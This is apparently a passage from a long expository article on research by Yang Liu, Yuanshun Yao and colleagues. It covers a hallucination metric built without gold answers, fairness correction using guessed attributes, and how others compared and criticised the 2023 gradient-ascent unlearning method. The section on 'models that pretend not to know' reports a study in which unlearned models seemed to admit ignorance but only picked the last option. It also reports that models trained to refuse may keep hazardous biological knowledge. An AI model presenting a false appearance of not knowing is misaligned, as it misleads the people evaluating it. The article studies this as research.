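A safety label has only a few possible values, whereas a chatbot can answer a question in countless ways. To measure how often it makes things up, researchers usually compare its answers with correct ones written by people. *Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human answers with those of other language models. Jiaheng Wei of Santa Cruz and Hongyi Guo, by then at Northwestern University, did the work as interns at ByteDance Research, and the other four authors, including Liu, listed it as their affiliation.

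Their metric, FEWL, scores an answer higher the more it resembles the answers of these reference models, with more weight on models that seem reliable on the subject. Identifying those models is hard without a correct answer, so the researchers used a model to generate deliberately wrong answers, such as "Watermelon seeds are poisonous", and then a corrected version of each. A reference model gets more weight if its answer is closer to a corrected version than to a wrong one.

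FEWL then subtracts a penalty. Suppose a model says that the primary colors in traditional painting are red, green and blue. That is the right answer to a similar question about digital screens. The penalty therefore measures how closely the tested answer resembles the reference models' answers to neighboring questions. Leaving out a function that compresses both terms, the score for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

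$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\lambda_i(x)\, s\big(y, h_i(x)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s\big(y, h_i(x'_k)\big)\Big],$$

where $h_i$ is one of $N$ reference models, $\lambda_i$ its weight, $s$ the similarity of two answers, and $x'_1, \dots, x'_K$ the neighboring questions. The structure is that of peer loss: agreement on the same item minus agreement on other items.

On 940 questions from the CHALE dataset, FEWL with GPT-4 as the reference scored the correct answer above the false one 73.18% of the time. The rate was 65.88% when answers were compared with a single GPT-4 answer, and guessing would give 50%. FEWL with equal weights reached 69.86%, so the weighting accounts for almost half of the gain over the single-answer comparison. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as the reference, FEWL still reached 70.36%. Wei and colleagues put the cost at less than 30 cents per 1,000 answers.

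To save time, however, they used several answers from one model in this test instead of answers from several models. Several answers from GPT-4 are likely to repeat the same misconceptions. The paper's proof that the best model gets the highest expected score assumes that the reference and tested models' answers are independent given the best answer. Models trained on much of the same web text will often violate this assumption, and a misconception they all share would earn a high score.

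The researchers also used FEWL to choose training answers for OPT-1.3B, one of the models in the unlearning experiments. GPT-4 rated the retrained model's answers above the original model's in 71.58% of comparisons, compared with 76.40% when the researchers chose the training answers using the correct labels. The FEWL result may be inflated because GPT-4 was also the reference model, but it was still 70.37% with GPT-3.5 as the reference.

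### Measuring fairness with guessed attributes

A company may want to know whether its comment filter treats men and women equally, but it often has no record of its users' sex, and the law may prevent it from asking. Many companies guess sensitive attributes instead, for example by inferring race from names or postal codes. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) treats these guesses as noisy labels in order to correct fairness measurements. Zhaowei Zhu was at Santa Cruz and did part of the work as an intern at ByteDance AI Lab, while Liu and the other three authors listed ByteDance as an affiliation.

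Suppose a filter removes 30% of group A's comments and 10% of group B's, a gap of 20 percentage points. Of the people guessed to be in A, 20% are really in B, and of those guessed to be in B, 30% are really in A. If these mistakes are unrelated to the filter's decisions, the company will measure removal rates of

$$0.8 \times 30\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 26\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3 \times 30\% + 0.7 \times 10\% = 16\%.$$

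The gap appears to be only 10 points because it has shrunk by the factor $1 - 0.2 - 0.3 = 0.5$, just as the expected peer loss did. A company that knows the four shares can treat these as two equations with two unknowns and recover the 30% and the 10%. Zhu and colleagues did this in general form by combining the noise transition matrix, which gives the chance of each guess for each true group, with the group sizes and inverting the result.

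They estimated the matrix without knowing anyone's true group by using three separate guesses per person and counting patterns of agreement, as in the method for finding wrong safety labels. If each guess is better than chance and their mistakes are independent, three guesses are enough, but fewer are not.

They tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will commit another crime within two years. Three programs guessed from names whether each person was black, with an average accuracy of 68.85%. The true gap in the predictions was about 0.2. Measurements that used the guesses directly were off by 41% to 51% of the true gap, depending on the prediction model. The correction reduced the error to between 11% and 31%.

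These results come from a simplified version called Global, which uses one transition matrix for everyone. The researchers' theory calls for Local, which estimates a separate matrix for each decision that the model makes, but Local did worse on COMPAS. For two of the seven prediction models, it was slightly less accurate than no correction. The researchers suggested that the conditions on the guesses might not hold within the smaller subsets that Local uses.

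However, Global can miss a real difference between groups. Suppose there are 100 people in each guessed group, with one comment per person and the same shares of wrong guesses as before. The filter removes 20 comments from each group, all by people who are really in A. The true removal rates are then 36% for A and 0% for B, but the measured rates are both 20%, so Global's estimates are also equal. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves by counterexample that a model can be fair with respect to the most probable guess and unfair with respect to the truth.

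The correction can also do harm when the guesses are fairly good. In a test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the researchers measured whether a smile detector treated men and women alike. When the guesses were 82.44% accurate, the uncorrected gap was off by 7.37%, the Local correction by 5.05% and the Global correction by 20.58%. When they were only 58.45% accurate, the error was 77.76% uncorrected, 19.80% with Local and 9.41% with Global. If the guesses are so poor that 45% of each guessed group is wrong, the measured gap shrinks to a tenth of its true size, and correcting it multiplies any sampling error by ten.

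Zhu and colleagues nevertheless preferred weak guesses, because they reveal less about individuals. If a program gives the wrong group 40% of the time, seeing its guess changes the odds on a person's true group by a factor of at most 1.5. But the method needs three guesses, and if they were independent and agreed, together they would change the odds by a factor of about 3.4.

They advised using the correction when at least 15% of the guesses are wrong or the gap is at least 0.1, and choosing Local if the guesses are independent and Global otherwise. They suggested checking independence with a standard statistical test on the guesses. The choice depends on whether the guesses are wrong together, and the test cannot settle this because two good guesses about the same person will usually agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. A company can only check for shared mistakes if it knows some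 people's true groups.

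## How other researchers used and criticized the unlearning method

Some researchers cited the 2023 paper to acknowledge it or to give background. Others ran its method alongside their own and compared the results, and only these comparisons test the method.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, put an unlearning paper by the team on its list of the best machine learning safety papers of 2023, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China*. Concordia did not give the title, but it was probably *Large Language Model Unlearning*, because Yao, Xu and Liu's other joint unlearning paper came out in 2024.

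*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), for example, cites the 2023 paper as background. Its introduction cites the paper, alongside work going back to 2015, for the general idea that unlearning can remove or suppress unwanted knowledge. Such a citation shows that the paper is known in the field, but not that the method works.

In *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024), Zheyuan Liu of the University of Notre Dame and colleagues used the method as a baseline for their own, SKU. They ran gradient ascent with random mismatch on three models, took the forget set and normal set from the same datasets as the original paper, and had GPT-4 judge which answers were harmful.

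| Model | Method | Harmful rate, seen prompts | Harmful rate, unseen prompts | Perplexity, normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | None | 54% | 58% | 31.51 |
| | Ascent with mismatch | 3.5% | 4% | over 1,000 |
| | SKU | 3% | 4% | 25.46 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 57% | 55% | 19.84 |
| | Ascent with mismatch | 3.5% | 5% | over 1,000 |
| | SKU | 3% | 3.5% | 24.86 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 55.5% | 56.5% | 19.53 |
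| | Ascent with mismatch | 5% | 4.5% | over 1,000 |
| | SKU | 3% | 4% | 24.27 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. A score of 20 means the model typically gave each token a probability of 1 in 20, and a score above 1,000 usually means the text is gibberish. The harmful rates are consistent with those of Yao and colleagues, even with a different judge. The perplexity scores do not fit their conclusion that the quality of normal answers stayed similar.

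The comparison may be unfair to the 2023 method, however. The main text describes the baseline as gradient ascent plus random responses and doesn't mention the KL term, which Yao and colleagues had found they needed to protect answers to normal prompts. SKU's answers to normal prompts were fluent but also far from the original model's. When scored for similarity to the original answers, the original Llama 2 7B got 0.85, SKU −1.21 and ascent with mismatch −2.00. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so these figures now mainly show how the method did against an early competitor.

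SKU works by making a model worse first. Liu, Dou and colleagues train a copy to give harmful answers, including answers to the wrong harmful questions, and to depart from the original on normal prompts. They then subtract the change from the original parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_o - (\theta_{\text{bad}} - \theta_o)$$

For a single small step of training on harmful answers, this gives exactly the same result as gradient ascent. Over many steps the two differ, because ordinary training on a harmful answer slows down as the loss approaches zero, while gradient ascent has no stopping point.

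### A loss with no upper limit

The main technical objection to gradient ascent is that it has no stopping point. The loss on a bad token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. A language model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Ascent lowers the bad token's score in proportion to $1-p$, which is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.99 when $p$ has fallen to 0.01. The largest reductions therefore apply to tokens that the model has practically stopped producing. These needless updates also damage the model's other answers, which depend on the same parameters.

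*Negative Preference Optimization*, by Ruiqi Zhang and three colleagues at UC Berkeley and Salesforce, proposes a replacement for the ascent term, known as NPO. They started from direct preference optimization, a simpler alternative to RLHF that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and kept only the worse answers. For a bad answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \ln\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_o(y \mid x)},$$

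averaged over the forget set. Here $P_\theta$ is the current model's probability for the whole answer, $P_o$ is the original model's, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the user chooses. Training lowers this loss. As the bad answer becomes less likely, $r$ approaches zero and so does the loss, which cannot go any lower.

The gradient is the one from ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

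At the start $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the weight drops to about 0.02 when the answer is 100 times less likely than at the start, and to 0.0002 when it is 10,000 times less likely, so examples that the model has already unlearned almost stop affecting it. With a smaller $\beta$ the weight drops more slowly, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent.

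Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The parameters therefore drift more slowly under NPO, but still without limit.

They then tested both on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors appear nowhere else, researchers can train a model that has never seen some of them and compare unlearning with the classical standard of retraining. When 10% of the authors had to be forgotten, NPO combined with ordinary training on the rest was the only method that both passed a statistical comparison with the retrained model and kept the model useful. Gradient ascent with a KL term, which resembles the 2023 method without mismatch, failed. When only 1%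 had to be forgotten, ascent did best at the sixth step and then deteriorated quickly. Stopping early could help, but the right moment varied without a clear pattern.

A model passes this comparison if a test on at most 300 questions finds no significant difference between the two models' outputs, but this doesn't establish that the models are the same.

### Models that pretend not to know

NPO can also ruin a model. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods, five of them based on gradient ascent, to see whether an unlearned model stays useful, admits that it doesn't know the forgotten material, and still admits this when asked again. The material to forget was hazardous biological knowledge from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects.

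The table shows how unlearning affected the abilities that Zephyr 7B, an open chatbot model, was meant to keep. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on other data, SimNPO is a simplified NPO, and RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set.

| Method | Score on a general knowledge exam | Factual questions answered correctly | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
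| None | 58.5 | 1,591 | 99% |
| GradDiff | 42.6 | 53 | 0% |
| NPO | 43.7 | 53 | 0% |
| SimNPO | 49.5 | 1,332 | 95.4% |
| RMU | 57.5 | 1,597 | 98.4% |

The other two ascent methods also scored exactly 53 and 0%. Four models are unlikely to get the same score by coincidence, so 53 is probably the score for meaningless output. SimNPO did much better here, but a second model of similar size answered 39 questions correctly after SimNPO, compared with 1,720 before.

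Gu and colleagues also added a fifth option, "I don't know", to the multiple-choice questions. Models unlearned with ascent methods often chose it, which looked like honesty. The researchers then replaced it with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California. Zephyr unlearned with NPO chose "I don't know" 71.01% of the time and the weather sentence 71.12% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the options, these rates fell to 19.24% and 17.65%, about what guessing would give, because the model had been choosing the last option regardless of its content.

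These results count against gradient ascent, but they do not show how much of the damage is unavoidable. Gu and colleagues downloaded most of the ascent models already trained, so the damage may partly reflect other people's training lengths and settings. They also did not test the full 2023 method, which includes KL and mismatch terms. They attributed NPO's failure to a loss that grows without limit, like that of gradient ascent, but NPO's loss falls to zero as the probability of the bad answer approaches zero. Slow drift over too many training steps is a more plausible explanation.

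### Suppressed answers and removed knowledge

Gu and colleagues trained a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. On the second model, this raised the share of refusals from 5.92% to 15.01%, but accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell only from 71.09% to 70.70%. A model trained to refuse may therefore still contain the knowledge behind the answers. This is a reason to doubt that the 2023 variant with a fixed refusal removed any knowledge, though nobody ran this test on it.

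Ascent methods do lower accuracy. NPO reached 27.65% on the same questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But a broken model that always picks the same letter would also score about 25%, so a low score is good evidence of forgetting only if the model still answers other questions normally.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that later tests had recovered supposedly forgotten material from unlearned models.

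Yao and colleagues aimed only to stop bad answers, not to remove knowledge. That may be enough for a company that controls all access to its own chatbot. Zhang and colleagues likewise wrote that gibberish or excessive refusals "may be tolerable" if the aim is only to prevent undesirable content, but not if the model should behave like a retrained one.

This defense works less well for some of the uses that the 2023 paper proposed. A person who withdraws consent to the use of their data presumably wants it removed, and a model that retains the data but doesn't output it fails to meet that request. The defense is also weaker for a company that publishes its model's parameters, because the company no longer controls how people use the model.

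### How the authors revised their position

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning* was joint work between ByteDance and several universities. Its 14 authors included all three people who wrote the 2023 paper. The first author, Sijia Liu, was at Michigan State University and IBM. Yao and Xu listed ByteDance Research as their affiliation, and Yang Liu listed both ByteDance and UC Santa Cruz.

The paper sets a higher standard for unlearning than Yao, Xu and Liu did in 2023. It says unlearning should remove both the target's influence and the abilities that depend on it, and leave everything else intact. It stresses that researchers must first define what the model should forget and where the forgetting should end, a boundary it describes as unclear in much earlier work.

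They also wanted harder tests of both what a model forgets and what it keeps. To test whether a model has forgotten a fact, they wanted researchers to try paraphrases, questions that take several steps of reasoning, and other languages. They also wanted checks on closely related knowledge that the model should keep, such as econometrics after it has unlearned economics. The 2023 experiments were easier on both counts because they tested forgetting with unseen prompts from the same dataset and retention with normal questions mostly far removed from the harmful ones.

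Liu, Yao and colleagues later warned that gradient ascent is sensitive to its settings and can collapse when used alone, and they presented NPO as an improvement. They still argued, as in 2023, that unlearning is an alternative to RLHF that needs fewer resources.

Yang Liu and colleagues at Santa Cruz and the consulting company Accenture later proposed a method called FLAT in *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which they presented at the ICLR conference in April 2025. The paper does not list ByteDance among its affiliations. The 2023 method needs a normal set and a copy of the original model for comparison, but FLAT needs neither. The researchers argued that normal data can even do harm, because similar questions may appear in both the normal data and the data to be forgotten, and training on both blurs the boundary between them.

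FLAT pairs each forget-set prompt with a template answer, such as "I don't know" or something irrelevant. It then trains the model to tell the two answers apart as sharply as possible, using an f-divergence, a general type of measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In one version, the loss is

$$L_{\text{FLAT}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(p_f) - \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(p_e),$$

where $p_f$ is the average probability of the tokens in the bad answer, $p_e$ is the same average for the template, and $\tanh$ is a function that rises from 0 to about 0.76 as its input goes from 0 to 1. If $p_f = 0.9$ and $p_e = 0.1$, the loss is about 0.31. If training reverses the two, it is −0.31. It can never fall below about −0.38, so the model cannot keep improving its score by wrecking itself.

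Using probabilities instead of their logarithms also makes the push against a bad token fade as its probability $p$ falls, because the push is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$ instead of $1-p$. At $p = 0.01$, it is about a hundred times weaker. The drawback is that the push toward the template is also weak if the model initially gives the template a very low probability.

Wang and colleagues reported that FLAT unlearned better than existing methods and did little damage to the model's other abilities. They tested it on *Harry Potter*, on TOFU, and on the news articles in MUSE, another unlearning benchmark. The comparisons on the first two included the 2023 method. FLAT still requires someone to choose a suitable template. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) notes that FLAT shifts probability toward a hand-designed safe answer without directly estimating what a model trained only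 on the remaining data would output.

### Gradient ascent in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025, gradient ascent was no longer the leading method. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) names NPO and RMU as the two state-of-the-art approaches. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) still describes raising the loss on the forget set as a common choice, but repeats the objection that this loss has no upper limit and that maximizing it often leads to collapse. It instead proposes training the model to give every token the same score. The loss is zero when the scores are equal, which gives training a definite endpoint.

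Some researchers were still trying to fix gradient ascent. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) proposes a smoother version that trains on the forget set together with normal data the model generates itself. Both this paper and *Replay What Matters* (2026) list the 2023 method among existing methods under the name LLMU, and describe it in almost identical words as gradient ascent with two extra terms.
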